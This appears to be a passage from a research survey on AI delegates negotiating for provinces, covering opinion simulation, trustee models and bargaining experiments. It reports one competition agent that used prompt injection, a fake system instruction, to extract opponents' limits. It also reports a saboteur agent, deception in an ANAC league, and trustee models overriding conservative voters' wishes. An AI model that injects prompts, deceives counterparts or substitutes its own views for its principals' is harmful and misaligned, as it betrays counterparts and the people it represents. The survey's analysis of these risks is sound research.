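A province's delegate mostly needs to know how many residents hold each view, and a model can estimate this well despite many errors about individuals if those errors cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want the barrier. One model mistakes 20 supporters for opponents and 20 opponents for supporters. It is right about only 60 people, but it correctly predicts 60 supporters. Another model gets every supporter right but mistakes 20 opponents for supporters. It is right about 80 people, but it predicts 20 supporters too many because all its errors are in the same direction.

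Bargaining can require more than a correct total. The eastern delegate also needs to know how strongly the fishing villages object, and whether the people who want the barrier would accept a tax to pay for it. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers can distort the spread of opinion and the relationships between answers even when the averages look plausible. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that twins answering questions about distrust of the health care system gave more concentrated answers than people did, and concluded that models struggle to reproduce extreme responses and minority attitudes. A delegate with this weakness would probably ask for too little compensation for the villages.

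The counting rule can reduce the effect of such errors. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. Proportional methods such as equal shares, which gives every voter the same amount of a common budget to spend on projects, produced fairer results and fairer representation through AI, especially for people likely to abstain. This is encouraging for a province that wants to include residents who never vote, although people in these elections chose among options and did not bargain over them.

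### Brazilian voters

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports the Brazilian study that later became a chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis. During the 2022 election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals on a public website. The researchers trained each model on the choices of half the volunteers and had it predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and most of the others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

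The more demanding baseline was the rule that everyone sides with their own camp's candidate, Lula on the left or Bolsonaro on the right. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing voters chose one of Lula's proposals, every model predicted this at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The rule can't choose between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models got 65% to 77% of those choices right. Predicting such choices matters for a mandate because a delegate often has to decide which of two things its own side wants more.

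All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one. Three models were also slightly better at predicting younger people. Most of the volunteers were liberal, but the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the makeup of the sample can't fully explain the gaps.

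To test how well the models predicted the group's overall preferences, Gudiño and colleagues calculated how often each proposal won its comparisons. A random 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in the whole group's results. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. A province that can interview few of its residents therefore has the most to gain from a model. But the population in this test was the 267 volunteers, not Brazil. The models are also several generations old, and they sometimes changed their answer when the two proposals swapped places.

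### Swiss parties

A political party resembles a jurisdiction more than a single voter does, because it has factions but must take one position. Gudiño-Rosero built digital twins of six Swiss parties from the votes, speeches and documents of 138 lawmakers between 2003 and 2023, and tested them on 12 proposals put to popular vote from 2024 onwards. An agent for each lawmaker wrote a position that followed the lawmaker's actual vote. A mediating model then drafted short joint statements, which the agents rated and criticised over five rounds.

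The measure of success was coverage, the share of a party's factions whose agents gave an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5 for how well a text represented them. The joint statements usually had better coverage than the party's own press release. A second test checked whether the agents resembled their lawmakers. Each agent rated the press releases, and so did a model given the same lawmaker's later speeches on the proposal. The two ratings should agree if the agent resembled its lawmaker.

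| Party | Proposals where the AI statement had better coverage | Correlation between agents' and speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The Centre's joint statements scored very well on coverage, but the agents that rated them hardly matched the lawmakers they simulated. A delegate could likewise report that every group at home feels represented, based only on its simulations of those groups.

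Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more dispersed, or that right-leaning politicians more often describe a situation while left-leaning ones call for a specific action. Biased training data is another possible cause. Parties write press releases partly to project unity, so the comparison with them also needs care. And a joint statement that mentions every faction's concerns can hide how much the factions disagree, which a negotiator would want to know.

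### Beyond rich countries

Models learn mostly from text produced in rich, well-connected countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) finds that models predict these perceptions well overall but make larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Depending on the model, income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries and internet access for 8% to 24%, though most of the variation has other causes. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), a study of 64 countries, also reports larger errors in poor and digitally disconnected regions, although it concerns life satisfaction rather than policy.

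A model made in a country may not represent its people better than a foreign one. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested American and Chinese models on opinion surveys from both countries. The Chinese model DeepSeek had no distinct advantage in simulating Chinese opinion, and writing the prompts in Chinese didn't consistently help. All the models missed the range of opinion among people with similar incomes or education. Training a model on citizens' own choices, as in Brazil, looks more promising, but a poor country may have less of the data this requires.

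Unequal accuracy could affect bargaining over the barrier, which costs 60 and is really worth 50 to each province. Suppose the western delegate knows its province's figure, while the eastern delegate has only a poor estimate of its own. If the delegates divide the apparent surplus equally, small errors roughly cancel out over many deals. An estimate of 58 makes the east pay 34 instead of 30, and an estimate of 42 makes it pay 26. Large errors don't cancel out, because the east can lose whether the estimate is too low or too high. With an estimate of 5, the delegates see no deal worth making and the east loses its gain of 20. With an estimate of 95, the eastern delegate would rather build the barrier alone than go without it, so the west can refuse to contribute and leave the east to pay 60 for something worth 50.

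Deals with several parts are even riskier. If the east must give up either some fishing rights or some irrigation water, and its delegate misjudges which one residents value more, the delegate will give away the wrong one, and the west has no reason to correct the mistake.

### Serving wishes or interests

Even a perfect prediction of residents' wishes leaves open whether a delegate should follow them. The politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. This is the trustee's view of the job, as opposed to the mouthpiece's. In one version of the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, a trustee model scored each option for an invented voter as

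U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit,

and voted for the option with the higher total. Lowering α gives more weight to the long term.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without any voter profile. On contested issues, these default views leaned liberal. When the models moved from predicting votes to serving long-term interests, their votes shifted towards the defaults, but the shift was very uneven:

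| Voters | Votes matching the model's default, as mouthpiece | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trusteeship overrode the predicted wishes of conservative and poorer voters far more than those of other voters. Larger models generally shifted more than smaller ones from the same developer, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

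The trustees shifted towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree, but the models' default view already matched the experts' on every one of those questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the shift came from good reasoning about voters' interests or from the models reverting to their own opinions. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether they approved of their trustees' choices.

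Suppose a conservative province and a liberal one use delegates that run on the same model and are instructed to serve residents' long-term interests. The delegates might agree quickly because much of the conservative province's position would already be missing when the talks began.

### Agents that speak for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested representatives that take part in a discussion. Their 746 American participants each went through three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities:

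- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and decided on its own.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On questions about the procedure's fairness, they closed 82%, and the remaining difference from direct discussion could be due to chance.

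Participants generally felt that their agents represented them accurately. But these judgements explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, which suggests that people wanted something besides accuracy. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". However, no participant debated with other humans, and participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people.

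Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people to see what gives an agent influence. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, spoke later or asked for specific numbers. Exaggerated numbers also helped, but less than honest ones. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Two provinces with equally accurate mandates could therefore get different deals because one could afford a better model or told its delegate to talk more. Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

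### The case against proxies

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to AI proxies for voters even if the proxies predict well. People who lose a vote need a reason to accept the result, and having had a fair chance to take part is one. A forecast of how they would have voted doesn't replace that chance. Taking part also has value in itself, which a proxy can't provide. Prediction treats preferences as fixed, but citizens partly form them by arguing and sometimes change them after meeting opponents. Proxies built on a few similar models may also narrow the range of views. Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal decisions but use them to help people inform themselves, debate and hold leaders to account.

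Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, argues instead that proxies would increase participation, because the realistic alternative to a proxy is usually no say at all. Citizens can't study every bill, so today they choose a representative every few years and have little say in between. Lavi proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that votes on all legislation. The citizen would decide how much freedom the agent has and could step in on any issue.

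This reply is strong for negotiations between jurisdictions, where ordinary residents rarely take part now. It is weaker on accountability. Residents can vote out a government whose envoy signs a bad treaty, but they may not know whom to blame if the treaty resulted from millions of small errors by their agents.

People can also change their opinions while an agent represents them. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points after their agent's discussion, compared with 15.4 points after a direct one. The agent would still need to hear about the change, so the objection is weaker if a delegate keeps consulting residents during the talks.

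Lavi assumes that developers will fix bias and errors, but discusses some problems that would remain. To restrain sudden swings of opinion, Lavi would make basic laws harder to change than others. Lavi also argues that people care less about political anonymity than they once did, but this overlooks the risk that a rival with detailed profiles of a province's residents could work out how far its delegate would go in bargaining. An opposing province would also have a strong reason to plant text that makes a model amplify some opinions or suppress others, an attack that Gudiño-Rosero simulated. Lavi's most serious worry is that only leaders willing to give up power would introduce such a system, and Lavi offers no solution beyond the hope that developing the idea gives it some chance.

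Voters haven't been enthusiastic about AI politicians so far. Gudiño and colleagues report that a campaign for an "AI mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. They point out that a single AI for everyone differs from a separate agent controlled by each citizen, so the result may be weak evidence about Lavi's proposal.

### What survey answers leave out of a negotiation

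A survey question has fixed options, and respondents give up nothing by choosing one. The Brazilian data show that a voter prefers clean energy to cheaper medicines, for example, but not how much clean energy they would give up for cheaper medicines. A delegate needs these exchange rates to decide which concession to offer. It also needs to know when residents would prefer no deal, and few people have thought about that before they see a concrete deal.

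Predicting people's starting positions also doesn't show how they would respond to the other side. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) compared groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. Assembly members started far apart and moved closer together. The AI groups started with about a third as much diversity and, if anything, drifted slightly apart. Their discussions scored about as well as human ones on measures such as respect and justification, so a reader wouldn't have noticed the difference from the transcripts alone.

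Flechtner then gave the agents distinct personas built from the survey answers of real assembly members. This made the AI groups more diverse than the human ones, but their views still didn't shift the way the humans' did. People in the human assemblies moved closer on both the underlying considerations and the policies, especially the policies. The agents moved closer on the considerations, but their policy rankings didn't converge at all. This was a small pilot with 60 discussions, three topics and two models. If the pattern holds, an eastern delegate might grant that the barrier would harm people downstream but still rank it first, even though the residents themselves would have changed their minds.

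Agents can also give way too easily. Anthis and colleagues first had their agents write policies in ordinary language, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Serious disagreement appeared only when the researchers imposed a fixed budget, so that more money for one priority meant less for another. Most bargaining between jurisdictions involves such trade-offs, which are missing from a survey of opinions on separate issues.

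A more direct test would withhold from the model people's judgements of whole deals, instead of their answers to single questions. Researchers could interview residents of two towns, let delegates negotiate over a shared project, and then ask the residents whether they would accept the result and which concessions they would have made differently. They could repeat the questions after residents had heard the other town's case, to check whether each delegate had anticipated how its own town's views would change.

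## Competitions and experiments with two AI negotiators

In most experiments with AI negotiators, researchers don't try to find out what a population wants. They assign a value to every possible outcome themselves, so they can measure exactly how much of the available gain each agent secured and how much the two sides wasted.

### Negotiating programs before language models

Computer scientists have tried since the 1980s to build programs that negotiate for people. Since 2010, they have compared their programs in an annual tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). It began with 7 entrants, and in 2025 it attracted 142 researchers in 42 teams, as Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

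The agents usually take turns to make offers, as in Rubinstein's model, but they can also walk away. They face a deadline, which may be 60 seconds or a fixed number of rounds. If they don't agree, each gets its reservation value, which is what the disagreement point is worth to it. The deadline replaces Rubinstein's discounting, so a deal keeps its full value until time runs out, after which no deal is possible. Offers usually cover several issues at once, and each agent knows its own utilities but not its opponent's.

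*Decoupling negotiating agents to explore the space of negotiation strategies* divides an agent's strategy into three parts:

- **Bidding rule:** chooses the next offer.
- **Opponent model:** estimates what the other side wants.
- **Acceptance rule:** decides when to take the other side's offer.

Many bidding rules use a formula for giving ground as the deadline approaches. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits Faratin, Sierra and Jennings with introducing such formulas in 1998. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, use a version in which time t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. The agent gives its own utility the weight

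F(t) = δ(1 − t^(1/e)),

and the remaining weight goes to making the offer attractive to the opponent. The number δ sets how much the agent favours itself at the start, and e sets how early it gives ground.

The same curve can set a price. Suppose the eastern delegate first offers to pay 10 for the flood barrier and will raise its offer to 50 by the deadline. With δ = 1, its offer at time t is 10 + 40t^(1/e).

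| Value of e | Offer halfway through | Offer with a tenth of the time left | Offer at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (stubborn) | 11.3 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 1 (steady) | 30 | 46 | 50 |
| 2 (eager) | 38.3 | 47.9 | 50 |

Now suppose the western delegate starts by demanding that the east pay 50 and lowers its demand towards 10 along the same kind of curve. Two steady delegates agree on 30 halfway through the talks. If a stubborn eastern delegate faces a steady western one, the east pays only 19.8, and they agree after about three quarters of the time. If both are stubborn, the east pays 30 again, but they agree with only 13% of the time left. At e = 0.01, they would agree with less than 1% left, so a slow computer or a late phone call to a minister could make them miss the deadline and lose the barrier.

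Opponent models matter most when there are several issues to trade. The agent built by Renting and colleagues estimates its opponent's preferences from how often the opponent asks for each option. According to an analysis they cite, this simple method performs almost as well as knowing the preferences exactly. But an opponent that expects the other side to learn from its offers can make misleading ones.

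Deception was the official challenge of one of the competition's 2026 leagues. In an example from ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), Anna and Bart divide a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can present giving them up as a sacrifice and ask for all the cherries and apples in return. Agents in this league earned a score for their deal, and the two agents in each negotiation split an extra point in proportion to how accurately each had estimated the other's preferences. An agent with an accuracy of 0.8 facing one with 0.4 would get two thirds of the point.

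Anna can only do this because she knows what Bart wants. A rival can use opinion polls to learn a lot about what a population wants, so a province may be in Bart's position more often than a private company is.

Under one common and quite simple acceptance rule, an agent accepts any offer about as good for it as the one it would make next, and lowers this standard near the deadline.

Renting and colleagues found no single strategy that works best everywhere. They used software to tune an agent's settings on 56 scenarios against 20 opponents, then entered the agent in a tournament with new scenarios and opponents. It scored 5.1% more than the runner-up. Without the tuned agent in the tournament, the best agent would have won by about 0.01%.

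More elaborate reasoning doesn't always help. In ANAC's supply-chain league, agents buy materials and sell products for simulated factories. In 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules suited to the market instead of complex models of their opponents. One winner refused any price below its expected production and storage costs. Another tried to reach agreements quickly by sharing the surplus proportionally.

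Another 2025 league had one agent negotiate with several others in turn, as a province might when buying water from its neighbours. Planning for every combination of later deals quickly exhausted the computers' memory. One of the two joint winners bargained as if no more deals would follow.

### The MIT competition

Language models made it possible to instruct a negotiating agent in ordinary words. To learn which instructions work, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so differences between agents came from their prompts. The researchers also told the model to behave as if it knew nothing about negotiation except the entrant's advice.

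In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent faced every other agent in both roles, for a total of just over 180,000 negotiations across the two rounds. The contracts covered several issues that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. Agents scored points for their own gains, the two sides' joint gains, brevity and the impression they left on their counterpart.

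| Exercise | Negotiations ending in a deal | Range across agents | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | 9–96% | 7.4 |
| Chair | 68% | 40–86% | 10.4 |
| Employment contract | 69% | 44–84% | 12.6 |
| Rental contract | 63% | 39–87% | 19.9 |

Agents that failed to reach a deal gained nothing in the furniture exercises and got only 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract exercises.

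Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and dominance, such as firmness and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score highly on both. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in both types of exercise. In the contract exercises, they also earned more points and created more joint value. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on joint value. In those negotiations, warmer agents claimed less for themselves and more dominant agents claimed more. Warmth therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing impasses.

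An invented example shows how this could work in the barrier talks. A warm delegate that gains 18 in 80% of talks averages 14.4 per talk. A ruthless one that gains 24 in 55% of talks averages 13.2, even though it gains more from each deal it signs.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it also did poorly at claiming value for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well on deals reached, its own gains, joint gains and its counterparts' satisfaction.

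These results don't establish that warmth itself caused the difference, because entrants who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. The opposing agents also all ran on the same model, and a different model might keep negotiating with a rude agent for longer. Entrants apparently expected toughness to help. Among the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant after the entrants saw how their first agents performed.

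One of the agents that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", tricked its opponents into revealing their limits. It sent them a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Security researchers call this type of attack prompt injection. The agent then pressed for the terms its opponents had revealed. They rated the experience very poorly, which hurt the agent's overall result, but that would not help a province whose delegate had already revealed its limit.

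The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by reasoning step by step about its role, its priorities and its walk-away point. Its prompt included an instruction to hide this analysis from the other side. A government could go further by keeping its final limit in a separate program that only approves or rejects proposed deals. A negotiating model without access to the limit can't reveal it, although a rival might still work it out by testing many offers.

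### Bargaining when only one side knows the stakes

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models on a problem with a known theoretical solution. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including the companies' flagship models at the time, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer sells them to the public for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether expected demand is high (80 units) or low (40 units). The ideal order equals expected demand, and produces a surplus of about 2,160 when demand is high and about 960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand would like to appear to have low demand, because the seller might then accept a smaller payment. But it can only do so convincingly by ordering fewer goods than it could sell.

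Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive. Rational players in this game would always agree within two rounds. The models received all the relevant figures, including how heavily each side discounted later rounds, but no advice on strategy.

| Players | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Deals in which one side lost money |
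|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Older baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Theoretical equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | – |

The baseline models included GPT-4o-mini, which failed to reach a deal in roughly a third of the MIT competition's final-round negotiations. The two games differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that many of those impasses were due more to the entrants' competitive prompts and their agents' alternatives than to any inability of the model to agree.

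After discounting for delay, the models realised only 66% of the possible surplus, against 96% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this discounted result as a stress test, because a round between two models takes seconds. The extra rounds would matter to a province only if each one required something slow, such as consulting a minister.

The delays stem from the models' opening offers. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between high and low demand, whereas in equilibrium they would make an offer that gets the buyer to reveal its demand. Buyers who opened were mostly honest, asking for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. The models' reasoning shows that some high-demand buyers tried to pose as low-demand ones, but they did so least often in the conditions where the theory predicts it most.

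Liang and Xu told both sides to reject any deal that would lose them money, but 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in such a deal. Neither model reasons at length before answering. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older model that does. In most of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. The buyer's calculation is harder than the seller's, because the seller only has to cover a known cost.

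The models also departed from theory in how they divided the surplus. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, theory predicted it would get about 13%, but it got 40%. When it was much more patient, theory predicted about 91%, but it got 71%. Where theory predicted a very uneven split, all nine models divided the surplus more evenly, as human bargainers often do. A province in a weak position would benefit from this tendency, while one in a strong position would have a reason to train or instruct its delegate to avoid it.

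### When one side has the better model

Two provinces might not be able to afford equally good delegates. Liang and Xu tested this by pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini:

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

The stronger model, GPT-5.2, earned more than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. When the two faced each other, GPT-5.2 earned an average of 931 as the seller, compared with 680 for GPT-5-mini in that role, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer. Stronger models also got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' agents traded real possessions.

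Residents represented by the weaker model might not notice that they were getting a smaller share, because every mixed pair reached a deal and the total surplus was about as large as when both sides used the same model. The gap between the two mixed pairings is 17 percentage points of the surplus. In the barrier talks, where the surplus is 40, that would be worth about 7 to a province, and the loss would recur with every new agreement.

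The stronger model doesn't always win when the two come from different companies. Qwen3-Max was a flagship model, but as a seller it kept only 34% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21% against Gemini-3-Pro. It tended to offer prices a little above cost, while Gemini's opening offers would have given it 82% to 92% of the surplus. Gemini's advantage didn't appear when it bargained with a copy of itself, because the copy was just as aggressive. A government that tested a delegate only against itself would therefore learn little about how it would do against a neighbour's delegate. Liang and Xu recommend simulating the exact pairing beforehand.

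The researchers also reran the negotiations without any messages, so that the models exchanged only numbers. The broad differences between companies remained, so persuasive language can't fully explain them. But messages did change the results for some models. As a buyer facing a copy of itself, GPT-5-mini got 51% of the surplus without messages and 42% with them.

*PieArena* (2026) reports that giving agents extra software for reasoning about the two sides' joint intentions greatly improved weaker models but did little for the best ones. According to Liang and Xu, Zhu and colleagues warned in a 2025 study that agents acting for consumers can behave erratically and lose their users money.

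### Instructing a delegate to be patient

A government can also improve its terms by changing its delegate's instructions. In Liang and Xu's experiment, each side's patience was a number in the prompt, so a principal could tell its agent to act more or less patient than the principal really is. This is a form of strategic delegation.

Liang and Xu varied one side's stated discount factor while holding the other side's at 0.9. When delay was moderately costly (a true discount factor of 0.7), seven of the nine models did better as sellers if their prompts said 0.9. Bargaining theory recommends this kind of exaggerated toughness. But when the true figure was 0.9, five models did better as buyers if their prompts understated their patience. GPT-5-mini gained an average of 234 this way. A government that assumed tougher instructions always help would have lost money with those models.

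The principals in the experiment couldn't both choose their instructions at the same time, so the results can't show whether two governments that both exaggerate would cancel out each other's advantage, as in the treaty models, or cause more talks to fail.

Of the factors that Liang and Xu varied among matched pairs, patience had by far the largest effect on how the surplus was divided. But patience, the models' general capability, the buyer's demand and who went first together accounted for only about 15% of the variation. The rest includes differences between companies' models and chance differences between runs. Chance differences even out for a firm that signs thousands of contracts, but not for two provinces negotiating over a single barrier.

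### Models and human negotiators

Human negotiators are a more realistic benchmark than a theoretical equilibrium, because the alternative to an AI delegate is usually a human envoy. PieArena found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students. It also found that models differed in deception, how accurately they calculated, how well they followed instructions, and reputation, which comparing their deals alone would have missed. All four would matter to a government choosing a delegate, since a model that gets good terms by lying could damage relations with a neighbour for years.

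Human bargainers set a high standard in games like Liang and Xu's. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information usually reached agreement with little delay. They also cite a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues, which found that language-model agents were more inclined to agree than people, making bargaining more efficient but potentially more unequal.

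Outcomes also depend on who instructs the model. Liang and Xu describe work by Imas and colleagues (2025), who held the model fixed and varied the people writing the prompts. Differences between the people carried over into the outcomes and grew larger. With an AI delegate, individual officials would therefore still have influence, though they might exert it when writing the mandate rather than at the negotiating table.

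### When the payoffs belong to a population

The failures in these experiments would probably also occur when AI delegates represent populations. A model that accepts a loss even when it has a formula for its profit is unlikely to do better with a vague mandate. If a model can be tricked into revealing a furniture buyer's best offer, it might also reveal the best offer of a province it represents.

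The successes are harder to extend, because the agents knew their payoffs in dollars or points. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, and a province could similarly block any payment above the value of the barrier. But the check would rely on the government's own estimate of that value, so it would miss a losing deal caused by an overestimate.

Higher stakes may also change which strategy is best. A company with many suppliers can use a tough agent that loses some deals, as long as its average result is good, but a province that fails to get a barrier may flood for years. The province will also face the same neighbour in later talks, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters. They suggest that warmth might matter more, or work differently, when agents remember earlier talks.

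Finally, each agent had one principal with one set of priorities. Under the MIT competition's scoring, an eastern delegate's trade of fishing rights for cheaper flood protection would count as skilful bargaining if those rights mattered little to the province on average, no matter how much the fishing villages lost.

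## Experiments with three or more delegates and the coalitions they form

### Why a third party changes the problem

If two delegates can't agree, there is no deal. With three, any two may be able to make a deal without the other. Suppose the eastern, western and southern provinces have to divide a grant of 100 by majority vote, and each delegate cares only about its own province's share. As with the compensation for the east's three areas, a majority can overturn any split, and the proposals can go round in a cycle:

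| Proposal | East | West | South | Who prefers it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | – |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 | West and South |
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 | East and South |
| A again | 60 | 40 | 0 | East and West |

In game theory, the core is the set of deals that no coalition can improve on for all its members. Here the core is empty. Any two provinces can secure the whole 100 between them, so a deal would be in the core only if every pair received at least 100. Adding up the three pairs counts each province twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, but only 100 is available.

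The core depends on what smaller groups can get alone. If two provinces could get only 60 without the third, the three shares would need to total at least 90, and a split of 40, 30 and 30 would be in the core. The core also depends on the voting rule. If all three provinces must agree, no pair can do anything alone, so every split is in the core and the theory can't predict which one they will agree on. If every majority must include the east, the only deal in the core gives the east everything, because the west and south can keep undercutting each other to become its partner.

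### Who decides what comes to a vote

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared majority rule with unanimity. GPT-4.1 played the representatives of three groups and was told in each role to get the best payoff for that group. One representative chose the only offer that came to a vote, and if the vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff. Twelve of the games had a conflict of interest but also one compromise that would have helped everyone. Ali ran two versions of each game under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, each at one group's expense. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone.

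Unanimity protected the weakest group, but usually at the price of no deal at all. A second experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, suggests why. In one of its games, the representatives had these options:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
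| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan worth 77 to its own group, but the second group's representative vetoed it, and the proposer's group ended up with 41. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57 that everyone had reason to accept.

In 60 such games under unanimity, the representatives agreed on a plan that helped everyone only 6 times. This rose to 31 when the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, but a proposer picking one of the four plans at random would also reach about 31. The voters did much better. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed all 83 of the others.

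In all 60 games, the group at risk had also requested a plan that helped everyone. Three provinces might therefore do better if any delegate could put a proposal to a vote, although Ali didn't test that rule. A second chance to make an offer might also help. But Ali's representatives knew every group's exact payoffs, which real delegates wouldn't know.

### A six-party game

Real negotiations usually involve several issues and private information. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which language models play six parties. A company wants to build a large facility and needs money from a ministry. The other four parties include an environmental group and a labour union. All six negotiate over five issues, including the location, the size of the government grant and compensation for neighbouring cities.

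Each party has private scores for the options, up to a total of 100, and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 turns, the company proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. Of the 720 possible deals, 55 would succeed and 12 would satisfy all six parties.

Abdelnabi and colleagues first told every agent to compromise. They then told some agents to be greedy, which meant maximizing their own scores while still aiming for agreement. In other games, one agent was a saboteur. It scored more if the talks failed, and was told to isolate another party by promoting deals that party would oppose but others might support.

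Their best model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with other models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, after correcting some errors in the scoring code. The table gives the share of games that ended in a successful deal:

| Instructions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
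|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Environmental group is greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Company is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone is greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses its own target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur has a named target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

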